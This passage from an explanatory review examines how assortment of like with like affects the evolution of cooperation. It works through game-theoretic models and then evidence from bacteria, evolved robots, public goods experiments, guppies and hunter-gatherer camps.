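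To compare the two end points, Nax and Rigos find the largest share of newcomers from an unassorted population that a fully assorted population can absorb and still return to full assortment. They use this share as a weight to calculate an expected payoff. The table applies their formulas to five games, assuming that assortment adjusts much more slowly than cooperation. In the underprovision dilemma, a variant of the snowdrift game, two cooperators earn more in total than a mixed pair. In the missing hero dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff, but a mixed pair earns the most in total.

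| Game | R | S | Payoff at r = 0 | Payoff at r = 1 | Share absorbed | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underprovision | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | all | 0.80 |
| Snowdrift | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 65% | 0.52 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.51 |
| Snowdrift | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | none | 0.14 |
| Missing hero | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | none | 0 |

The social loss, measured against full assortment, ranges from zero in the first game to 100 per cent in the last, and is 36 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. This measure understates the loss in games where mixed pairs do best. In the second snowdrift game, a mixed pair averages 0.55 per player, but the model excludes negative assortment, which would bring such pairs together.

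When voting changes r faster, full assortment becomes more robust in prisoner's dilemmas where S is below R − 1, as in the table, because r can rise before cooperation collapses. In the other games, full assortment becomes less robust.

A simple majority vote has similar effects. *Evolving assortativity and social conventions* (Wu, 2016) studies coordination games, in which partners do best by following the same convention. Suppose two followers of A earn 4 each and two followers of B earn 3 each. When an A-follower meets a B-follower, the first earns nothing and the second earns 3.5. B is safer, so under random matching with occasional mistakes it would prevail in the long run, although everyone would be better off with A. With a vote, an A majority chooses segregation, while a B majority chooses integration because B-followers also prefer to meet A-followers. Wu finds that voters always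 choose either complete segregation or as much integration as possible, and that the better convention is then always among those that can prevail in the long run.

Nax and Rigos attribute their all-or-nothing result to the absence of assortment costs in their model. They suggest that such costs could explain the intermediate levels of assortment found in reality.

### Inheriting a tendency to assort

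In *The Evolution of Assortment with Multiple Simultaneous Games*, Tudge, Jackson and colleagues model individuals that each inherit their own degree of assortment, r. With probability r, an individual plays against a clone of itself. Otherwise it joins a pool and plays against a random member. A penalty of 0.001 per unit of r stops r from drifting upwards when it brings no advantage. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns S and the defector T.

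If a fraction q of the pool cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff is

r + (1 − r)[q + (1 − q)S].

A cooperator's payoff rises with r at the rate (1 − q)(1 − S), so cooperators gain from more assortment only while the pool contains defectors. A defector's payoff, (1 − r)Tq, falls as its r rises. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half the population cooperates under random mixing, and a cooperator gains 0.25 per unit of assortment, which is 250 times the cost.

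A lone cooperator among defectors does better than they do only if its degree of assortment, r, exceeds −S/(1 − S). With S = −0.5, this threshold is 1/3. Mutations typically change r by only 0.05, so assortment cannot start to evolve in a prisoner's dilemma. In a snowdrift game, S is positive, so cooperators already exist and their r can rise from zero. In simulations with a single game, Tudge and colleagues found that assortment rose substantially only in snowdrift games.

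Playing several games at once can sustain selection for assortment. A bacterium might produce several substances that benefit its neighbours, with a separate gene for each but the same neighbours for all of them. The three games below show how cooperation in one can lead to cooperation in another. The last two columns give the r above which cooperators can invade and the r above which they take over completely, assuming everyone has the same r.

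| Game | T | S | Cooperators invade above | Cooperators take over above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second | 1.8 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Third | 2 | −0.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The first game is a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist until r reaches 0.33. By then they also coexist in the second game, a prisoner's dilemma, and this mixture favours more assortment until r reaches 0.44. At that level, cooperators can invade the third game. The process would not start without the first game. If S were −1 in the third game, cooperators would need an r of 0.5 to invade it, and the process would stall at 0.44.

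Tudge and colleagues simulated populations playing seven randomly chosen games. In one run that included a snowdrift game, assortment rose far enough to resolve the prisoner's dilemmas, while in another run without one, assortment stayed low. A quarter of the games in their range are snowdrift games, so seven random games include at least one 87 per cent of the time. A snowdrift game can start the rise in assortment, but the rise can still stall. Tudge and colleagues suggest that the cells of early multicellular organisms, which had to cooperate in many ways at once, may have gone through such a process.

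### Mutants that differ in assortment

The case for *Homo moralis*, whose degree of morality κ matches r, also depends on a fixed r. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, found that it does not hold if assortment evolves. Behaviour is then unstable if a selfish individual would want to change it, or if another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

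The donation game with B(x) = 2x − x² and C(x) = x² illustrates both kinds of instability. At r = 1/4, *Homo moralis* invests 0.2 and earns 0.32. A mutant that invests nothing and meets partners at random can invade because it earns 0.36. So can a mutant that invests 0.5 and meets only its own type, which earns 0.5.

If r is fixed at 1/4, no mutant can invade a population that invests 0.2. If r can also evolve, small mutations are enough for invasion. A mutant that invests 0.21 with an r of 0.30 and one that invests 0.19 with an r of 0.20 both earn 0.3207, which is more than the residents earn. Selection therefore favours higher investment combined with more assortment, and also lower investment combined with less assortment.

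Newton (2018) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that a population can resist all invaders only if it behaves efficiently and does not interact with other types, so that free riders meet only one another. Newton notes that such complete assortment may be impossible because mutants are not always easy to recognise, but that people may come close to it by shunning those who behave unusually.

Alger and Weibull (2018) still treat assortment as a given feature of the matching process in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey published after Newton's result. They point out that people interact mostly within geographic, cultural and linguistic groups, so carriers of a rare new trait often meet one another, perhaps without knowing it. This suggests a reply to Newton, which is that a mutation that changes someone's preferences need not change whom they meet if assortment comes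 from family life. The reply is weaker for people who can choose their partners.

Wang and Wu (2023) consider that case in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. In their model, pairs form and break up until no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Selfishness can fail because selfish pairs can get stuck with poor outcomes, and concern for the pair's total payoff can fail because people who care only about the total may accept an unfair share of it. One type that does at least as well as any other cares only about interactions with its own type and maximises the total payoff within them. It resembles Newton's exception in both respects, and it succeeds even if preferences are private. But Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner is effortless, so their model does not show whether assortment would survive if finding one took effort.

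### Costly assortment in a uniform population

Assortment can prevent a population from splitting into contributors and free riders. But if everyone invests the same amount x, each individual's payoff is π(x, x) whatever its own r, because it makes no difference whom anyone meets. If assorting itself lowers fitness, selection should therefore reduce it. This is an inference from the models above, not a result proved in any of them.

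Losing assortment could reduce payoffs by much more than it saves. Suppose assortment lowers an individual's payoff by 0.01 per unit of r in the same donation game. At r = 1/4, everyone loses 0.0025 this way and earns 0.3175. A mutant that invests the same but does not assort earns 0.32, so it spreads. As r falls, the level of investment it supports also falls, until everyone earns nothing. Assortment is then itself a social dilemma, because each individual does better by leaving others to assort.

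A mutant that is both more generous and more assorted could interrupt the decline. But if assortment cost 0.01 per unit, the mutant that invests 0.21 with an r of 0.30 would gain only 0.0002, while the less generous mutant would gain 0.0012.

The population can also split. In the snowdrift game with B(z) = 5z − z² and C(x) = 4.8x − 1.6x², this happens when the degree of assortment, r, falls below 0.2. Just below that point, about three quarters of the population invest fully, and their payoff rises by 0.5 per unit of additional assortment. If individuals inherit their own r together with their level of investment, assortment among the investors could recover. If the whole population shares one r, the outcome is less clear, because additional assortment lowers the non-investors' payoff by 3 per unit.

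Recurrent mutation can also preserve the benefit of assortment, if mutations are large. In the simulations by Tudge and colleagues, mutation kept reintroducing defectors, so selection slightly favoured assortment even where cooperators dominated. In a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.5, a cooperator gains 0.015 per unit of assortment when 1 per cent of the pool are defectors. The gain is much smaller when investments vary only slightly. If investments in the donation game vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an average investor gains 0.0001 per unit, a tenth of the cost that Tudge and colleagues assumed.

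Assortment that is a by-product of family life doesn't have this problem, because individuals gain nothing by giving it up. Siblings who grow up together meet often whether or not they differ in generosity. The life cycle can also make assortment hard to lose. Many multicellular organisms develop from a single cell, so their cells are nearly identical genetically, and Tudge and colleagues note that the single-cell stage may have evolved because it has this effect. But where relatives meet only because offspring stay near home, other pressures on dispersal, such as competition between relatives, could still change r.

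Institutions can maintain assortment if the people who benefit from it do not each decide whether to contribute to it. In the voting model, full assortment lasts even after everyone cooperates, because cooperators vote to keep the arrangement when they are doing well. If they voted on the current benefit of assortment instead, they would find none, and would have a reason to abolish it if it reduced their payoffs at all.

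Some people may also maintain assortment for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. *Social Connections and Cultural Heterogeneity* (Wu, 2016) models two cultural groups whose leaders work to strengthen ties among their own members, which increases assortment and can preserve both cultures. *The interplay of cultural intolerance and action-assortativity for the emergence of cooperation* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu, 2018) models two groups whose members dislike meeting each other, in a population where cooperators tend to meet cooperators. If the dislike is strong enough, it can be stable for one group to cooperate and the other to defect, because behaving differently helps them avoid each other. Intolerance then preserves the variation that makes assortment worthwhile, but only one group cooperates.

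## What do experiments and field studies show?

In the models, the degree of assortment is usually an assumption, and an experimenter can impose it by deciding which individuals share a test tube. Bacteria suit this work because they pass through several generations a day, and many of them release substances that take resources to make and that any neighbour can use.

### Bacteria and robots at set levels of relatedness

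The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* needs iron, but most of the iron around it is insoluble. Its cells release siderophores, molecules that bind iron and that any nearby cell can then take up, but some mutants make none. In 2004 biologists at Edinburgh and Bath confirmed that siderophore production is a social dilemma. When iron was plentiful, the mutants outgrew the producers, so making siderophores slows growth. When iron was scarce, cultures containing producers grew denser than cultures without them, and the mutants grew better beside producers than alone.

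The team then let populations of twelve test tubes evolve, starting with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. They founded each tube with one clone for high relatedness or two for low relatedness. They also varied who competed with whom. Under global competition, they pooled the cultures and drew the next founders from the mixture, so tubes that grew well contributed more founders. Under local competition, every tube contributed the same number. They ran each of the four combinations in four populations for about 42 generations.

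Siderophore producers did better when relatedness was high and when competition was global, and relatedness made less difference when competition was local. The two factors and their interaction explained 94 per cent of the variation in the final share of producers. Producers became significantly more common in one treatment, non-producers did so in two, and the fourth showed no significant change. The design determines one of these outcomes, because neither type can gain on the other if each tube holds a single clone and all tubes supply equal numbers of founders, however useful siderophores are. This is an extreme version of Taylor's result for patches of relatives, where competition among neighbours cancels the benefit of helping them.

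In the low-relatedness treatment of the siderophore experiment, r was closer to 1/2 than to 0 after the first round, because a cell in a tube with two randomly chosen founders shares its founder with about half of its tube-mates. The experiment therefore compared two fixed types at two fairly high values of r. It shows whether cooperation rises or falls with relatedness, but not how much siderophore a cell would evolve to make.

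The review *Siderophore mediated cooperation and virulence* adds that the success of each type depends on how common it is, and that strains with high mutation rates can do badly where cooperation is beneficial, because mutation makes neighbours less closely related. Some siderophores pose no dilemma. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, found that mutants that do not make the species' main siderophore cannot use other cells' supply. The genes for making and taking up the molecule are tied together, so a cell that stops contributing also stops benefiting, and cooperation needs no assortment.

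Locating a threshold requires more than two values of r. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used five, in simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a wall. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections of a neural network that controlled how it moved and whether it kept or shared the food it delivered. A robot earned c for each item it kept and nothing for each item it shared, which instead gave the other seven robots a total of b.

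Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, a robot's randomly chosen groupmate is its clone with an average probability of 42/56, or 0.75. Groups of six, one and one give 0.54, and groups of three, three and two give 0.25. Groups with no clones give 0, and groups made up entirely of identical clones give 1. They combined these five values with five ratios of c to b, and ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations in each of the 25 treatments.

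Robots evolved to share most of their food wherever r exceeded c/b, and little of it wherever r was lower. Where r equalled c/b, selection should favour neither more nor less sharing, and average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half. Populations in those treatments also diverged, with more than ten times as much standardised variance between them as in the other treatments.

This is a stronger result than a simulation of Grafen's rule would give, because the robots violated several assumptions behind Hamilton's rule. In two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, 40 to 44 per cent of single mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on a second gene in nearly three fifths of cases. But the payoffs were additive, with the same cost c and benefit b for every shared item. The theory therefore predicts a jump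 from no sharing to full sharing, and an intermediate level could evolve only by drift or mutation.

In groups of eight robots where six are clones of each other and the other two are each unique, a robot has either five clones in its group or none. With additive payoffs, only the average number of clones matters. If benefits levelled off, this unevenness would also affect whether the population split.

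*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a second robot simulation. In all ten runs with unrelated pairs, robots became good foragers but helped less often than they would have by chance. In the ten runs with pairs of clones, helping evolved to high rates.

### Microbes whose benefits do not add up

Real microbes seldom have additive payoffs. Damore and Gore (2011) point out in *Understanding microbial cooperation* that cooperators and defectors coexist in many laboratory systems, even though modellers often assume that defectors always win. In yeast, their main example, a cell that makes the enzyme invertase captures only about 1 per cent of the glucose it produces, and the rest diffuses to its neighbours.

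In the model Damore and Gore describe, when a fraction p of the cells produce invertase, a producer has access to 0.01 + 0.99p units of glucose and a non-producer to 0.99p. If growth were proportional to glucose, producers would take over if their cost were below 0.01 and die out if it were above. Measured growth instead rises roughly as glucose to the power 0.15, so the first traces of glucose increase growth far more than later additions do.

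A lone producer among non-producers grows at 0.01^0.15, or half the maximum rate, minus the growth it loses by producing, while the others do not grow. In a population of producers, a non-producer still has 99 per cent of the glucose and grows at 99.85 per cent of the maximum rate, so producing would add only 0.0015 of the maximum rate before that loss is subtracted. The two types should therefore coexist if the loss is between 0.0015 and 0.5 of the maximum rate. At a loss of 0.02, about 4 per cent of cells would produce. In the experiments, each type could invade a culture of the other.

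This result supports the snowdrift game with benefits that level off, under random mixing. It does not test the effect of assortment. Because the experimenters mixed two existing strains, it also does not show that a uniform population would have split into these types.

In *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010), Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler engineered bacteria, some of which, the cooperators, released a molecule that helped all the cells around them grow. They could change both how much making the molecule slowed a cell's growth and how strongly the molecule helped. Growth did not rise in proportion to the amount of the molecule, and they concluded that such nonlinear effects generally limit the predictive value of Hamilton's rule. This is expected from the game with synergy, because the fitted benefit there changes with the share of cooperators.

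A third experiment, published in 2010 by jeff smith, David Van Dyken and Peter Zee, measured that dependence directly in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather into a fruiting body, where some become spores. They estimated how many spores cooperators and defectors form at different shares of cooperators, without assuming that the relationship was linear. The curves imply that each type can invade the other, even without assortment.

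In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, van Veelen considers this the closest thing to a proper test of the rule, but finds two weaknesses. First, most of the nonlinearity comes from counting offspring rather than measuring growth rates. Populations grow exponentially, so equal steps in growth rate produce unequal steps in numbers. Growth rates of 1, 2 and 3, for example, multiply a population by 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 over one unit of time. Second, the experimenters chose the group compositions themselves, so their figure for relatedness describes the design rather than a natural population.

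Van Veelen counts 12 regression-based tests of Hamilton's rule in field studies of animals. Four found apparent violations, although the regression method should make violations impossible. The most likely explanation is that these four took relatedness (r) from one kind of data and fitness from another. The regression version of the rule holds only if r is the similarity of partners' behaviour in the sample used to measure fitness, whereas biologists may estimate r from genes.

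For example, suppose that siblings have a genetic relatedness of 0.5, but that their helping is correlated at only 0.3 in a small sample. If the fitted benefit is 3 and the fitted cost is 1.2, multiplying the benefit by relatedness gives 1.5, which is more than the cost, so Hamilton's rule appears to predict that helping will spread. Multiplying the benefit by the correlation instead gives 0.9, which is less than the cost and correctly predicts that helping will decline. A larger sample would usually reduce the difference between relatedness and the correlation.

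### When several cooperative traits evolve together

*Myxococcus* cooperates in several ways, which makes it useful for testing whether assortment favours cooperation in general or only some kinds of it. Its cells form fruiting bodies, hunt other bacteria by releasing antibiotics and enzymes, digest proteins outside the cell as they grow, and release substances that help nearby spores germinate. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) put populations through ten rounds of a life cycle that required all four.

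At the end of each round, the researchers transferred either 1 per cent or 15 per cent of the population. Clones from the 1 per cent lines kept their ancestors' ability to form spores and grew 3.3 times as much as clones from the 15 per cent lines, which had become much worse at forming spores. But the 15 per cent lines were better at killing prey. The tighter bottleneck therefore did not favour cooperation across the board, even though it should remove more of the rare variants and leave the survivors more closely related. The lines also differed in germination: all the spores of a 15 per cent clone germinated within four hours, while none of a 1 per cent clone's did.

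Kalathera and colleagues attribute the pattern to trade-offs between the traits, which also appear among natural populations of the species. Their model suggests that the cost of each form of cooperation matters too. Over two full life cycles, clones from the 15 per cent lines outcompeted their ancestors, while those from the 1 per cent lines only matched them. Measuring fruiting bodies alone would have suggested that looser bottlenecks simply destroy cooperation.

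The experiment is a limited test of assortment. Bottleneck size is an indirect way to change relatedness, and even the 1 per cent transfer contained about 100,000 cells, far more than the single founder that makes cells nearly identical. The detailed measurements come from three clones of one population per treatment, and the germination measurements from one clone per treatment.

### People who choose how much to give

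In public goods experiments, people receive tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, which grows and is shared equally among the group. Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni (2005) and Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Daniel Houser and Kevin McCabe (2007) compared random groups with groups sorted by past contributions. Talbot Page, Louis Putterman and Bulent Unel (2005) instead let participants see one another's past contributions and say whom they would like to be grouped with. In all three experiments, contributions stayed higher than in random groups.

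These experiments show how people learn and respond to incentives, not how strategies evolve. Nobody in them inherits a contribution level or leaves offspring, and one person may give very different amounts in different rounds. Sorting can also make giving profitable for a selfish person.

Suppose eight people have 10 tokens each and form two groups of four, and each group's pot is doubled and shared equally. Each token a person contributes returns half a token to them, so in random groups selfish people give nothing and everybody ends up with 10. Now suppose the four highest contributors are grouped together, with ties broken at random. If four people give everything and four give nothing, the contributors earn 20 each and the others earn 10. A free rider who gave everything instead would have a four in five chance of joining the top group, and would earn 17 on average.

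More people then have reason to give, until six give everything and two give nothing. The two free riders then earn 20 each because two contributors share their group. They would average 17.9 if they gave everything. The contributors average 16.7 and would earn 15 if they stopped giving. Nobody can gain by changing how much they give. The average payoff across all eight people is 17.5. High contributions in sorted groups therefore don't show that generous people have found each other, although that may happen too.

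People also adjust their giving to the particular partner, even when nobody sorts them. In *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, members of a real social group did a physically costly task. They worked harder for people they were closer to, in a way that resembled the effect of relatedness, and invested more in peers who valued the relationship at least as highly as they did. This departs from models in which each individual gives everybody the same fixed amount x, since a person who gives a friend 8 and a stranger 2 has no single x. The closeness of the tie works as a cue for how much to give, not as a probability of meeting one's own type.

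If evolution acted on preferences, as Alger and Weibull suppose, the relevant evidence is what motivates people, rather than how much they contribute. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger used choices in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games to estimate how much weight participants put on their own payoff, on other people's payoffs, and on what would happen if others acted as they do. This last, Kantian concern corresponds to κ, the degree of morality in *Homo moralis*. Their estimates suggest that both Kantian and other-regarding concerns influence choices.

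This makes it harder to explain giving by altruism alone, but it does not test the prediction that κ equals r. A test would require measuring how assorted the participants' ordinary interactions are, or were while the preferences evolved. Comparing people from societies with different degrees of assortment would come closer to a test, though such societies also differ in many other ways.

### Assortment in the wild

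Some organisms are highly assorted in nature. Biologists genotyped 75 fruiting bodies of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells divide into stalk and spores, and found that 69 contained a single clone. Average relatedness within the fruiting bodies was 0.975, which they calculated is high enough to keep out any costly cheat that gains by avoiding the stalk. The species also has a green-beard gene, *csaA*, which makes cells stick to one another. Damore and Gore report that this excludes cells without the gene from fruiting bodies. They also describe a green-beard gene in yeast, *flo1*, whose carriers stick together in clumps that protect the cells inside from harm such as a build-up of alcohol.

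Simonet and McNally (2021) compared species of human gut bacteria and found that relatedness also predicted how many cooperative genes a species carries (*Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*). Such a comparison covers far more species than an experiment can, but other differences between species that correlate with relatedness could explain the result.

Guppies are a better case for partner choice, since their assortment seems not to come from kinship. When a predator appears, some guppies approach to inspect it, and those that stay behind learn from them at no risk. Brask and colleagues caught wild guppies from eight populations in Trinidad and tested each fish twice, a day apart, with a predator behind a transparent barrier and a mirror so that the fish's reflection served as its partner. A fish's score was its average distance from a refuge. In seven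 of the populations, the same fish tended to score similarly both times, so guppies show consistent differences in cooperation, though the consistency is far from perfect. In the two populations from the river Aripo, stable differences between fish accounted for 43 and 27 per cent of the variation in scores.

They then released the fish from these two populations and photographed shoals five times a day for six days. Where predators were common, 61 fish were seen often enough to analyze, and those with similar scores shoaled together more than in 10,000 randomly reshuffled networks. Where predators were less of a threat, 102 fish showed no such pattern. Related fish did not shoal together more than others in either place.

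The measured assortment in the first population is probably lower than the true value because of random error in the scores. If stable differences make up 43 per cent of the variation in a single test, they make up about 60 per cent of the variation in the average of two, and the measured assortment would be about three fifths of its real size.

Even strong homophily can produce little assortment in cooperativeness. Fish in the second population strongly preferred others of similar length (assortativity coefficient 0.38), but smaller fish were only slightly more cooperative (correlation −0.21). If length were the only link between partners' cooperativeness, assortment would be about 0.38 × 0.21², or 0.017.

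The effect of assortment in the first population is less clear. Brask and colleagues studied one population at each level of predation, so any other difference between the two pools could explain the contrast. They recorded shoaling, not joint inspections, and did not measure whether cooperative fish survive better when they associate with other cooperative fish. Guppies also adjust to their partners, so fish that shoal together may become alike. The most cooperative fish did not have the strongest ties with one another, although one might expect them to if cooperators were choosing each other. Less cooperative fish also associated with one another.

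A similar pattern appears among people. Brask and colleagues compare their result with a 2012 study by Coren Apicella and others of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which the most and least cooperative people were more likely to have ties to people like themselves. The Hadza live in camps. *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping* describes camp membership as constantly changing, and suggests thinking of a Hadza person as part of a local population rather than a particular group. Ties are also less common between people who live further apart.

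If campmates give similar amounts because similar people choose to live together, individuals should keep their level of giving when they move. Kristopher Smith, Apicella and others tested this in a 2018 study that followed 383 people in 56 camps over several years. In every year surveyed, contributions in a public goods game varied more between camps and less within them than expected by chance. But there was little sign that individuals kept the same level from year to year, or that people who gave similar amounts were more likely to live together later. The best predictor of a person's contribution was what their current campmates gave. These results suggest that campmates gave similar amounts because of shared norms, reciprocity or local conditions, rather than because stable types sought each other out.

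The difference matters for selection. Suppose people in half the camps give 3 and people in the other half give 1, because each camp has its own norm. Someone who gives 3 always lives with people who give 3, so the statistical r is 1. Now suppose one person has an inherited tendency to give one unit less than the local norm. That person gives 2 in a camp where everyone else gives 3, or nothing in a camp where everyone else gives 1. The person's campmates are as generous as anyone else's, so the r that enters the selection gradient for this trait is zero. Statistical assortment could still affect which norms spread if people copied successful camps, but the evolving strategy would then be a norm, not an individual's inherited generosity.

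Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, studied food sharing and two experimental games among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. Cooperation also varied greatly between these camps, and people in camps with more stable membership shared more reciprocally. People who expect to meet the same neighbours again have a reason to give, whether or not those neighbours are like them.

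### Which predictions remain untested?

The best-supported prediction is that more assortment leads to more cooperation, with evidence from bacteria and especially from robots. These experiments have not tested whether investment rises gradually with assortment, as theory predicts when costs accelerate or benefits level off. The robots would be well suited to such a test. If the payoff rules gave sharing a fraction x of one's food the benefit 2x − x² and the cost x², robots at assortment r should evolve to share, on average, the fraction r/(1 + r), as in the donation game with those curves.

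Microbial experiments establish that benefits are often nonlinear, but this supports only the premise of the prediction about synergy. Cooperators should need a higher r to invade than to resist invasion when synergy is positive, and a lower r when it is negative. A test would start some populations with a few cooperators and others with a few defectors, run both at the same values of r, and find the r at which the outcome changes for each starting point. The *Pseudomonas* populations all began with half cooperators and half defectors, so they could not reveal a difference between the two thresholds.

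The prediction that assortment makes splitting less likely has the weakest support. Kalathera and colleagues come closest to testing it. Their lines with 15 per cent bottlenecks kept more variation than those with 1 per cent bottlenecks, including cooperative and exploitative types side by side, as the theory predicts if tighter bottlenecks raise relatedness. But a tight bottleneck also removes rare variants directly, and a population can hold several types without having split. A proper test would start with one clone whose production can change gradually by mutation, in conditions where it is known to split when well mixed, and raise relatedness until it no longer splits. Some *Pseudomonas* strains could be suitable. *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes mutants that still make a little of the main siderophore, and others that make even less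 and could exploit them.
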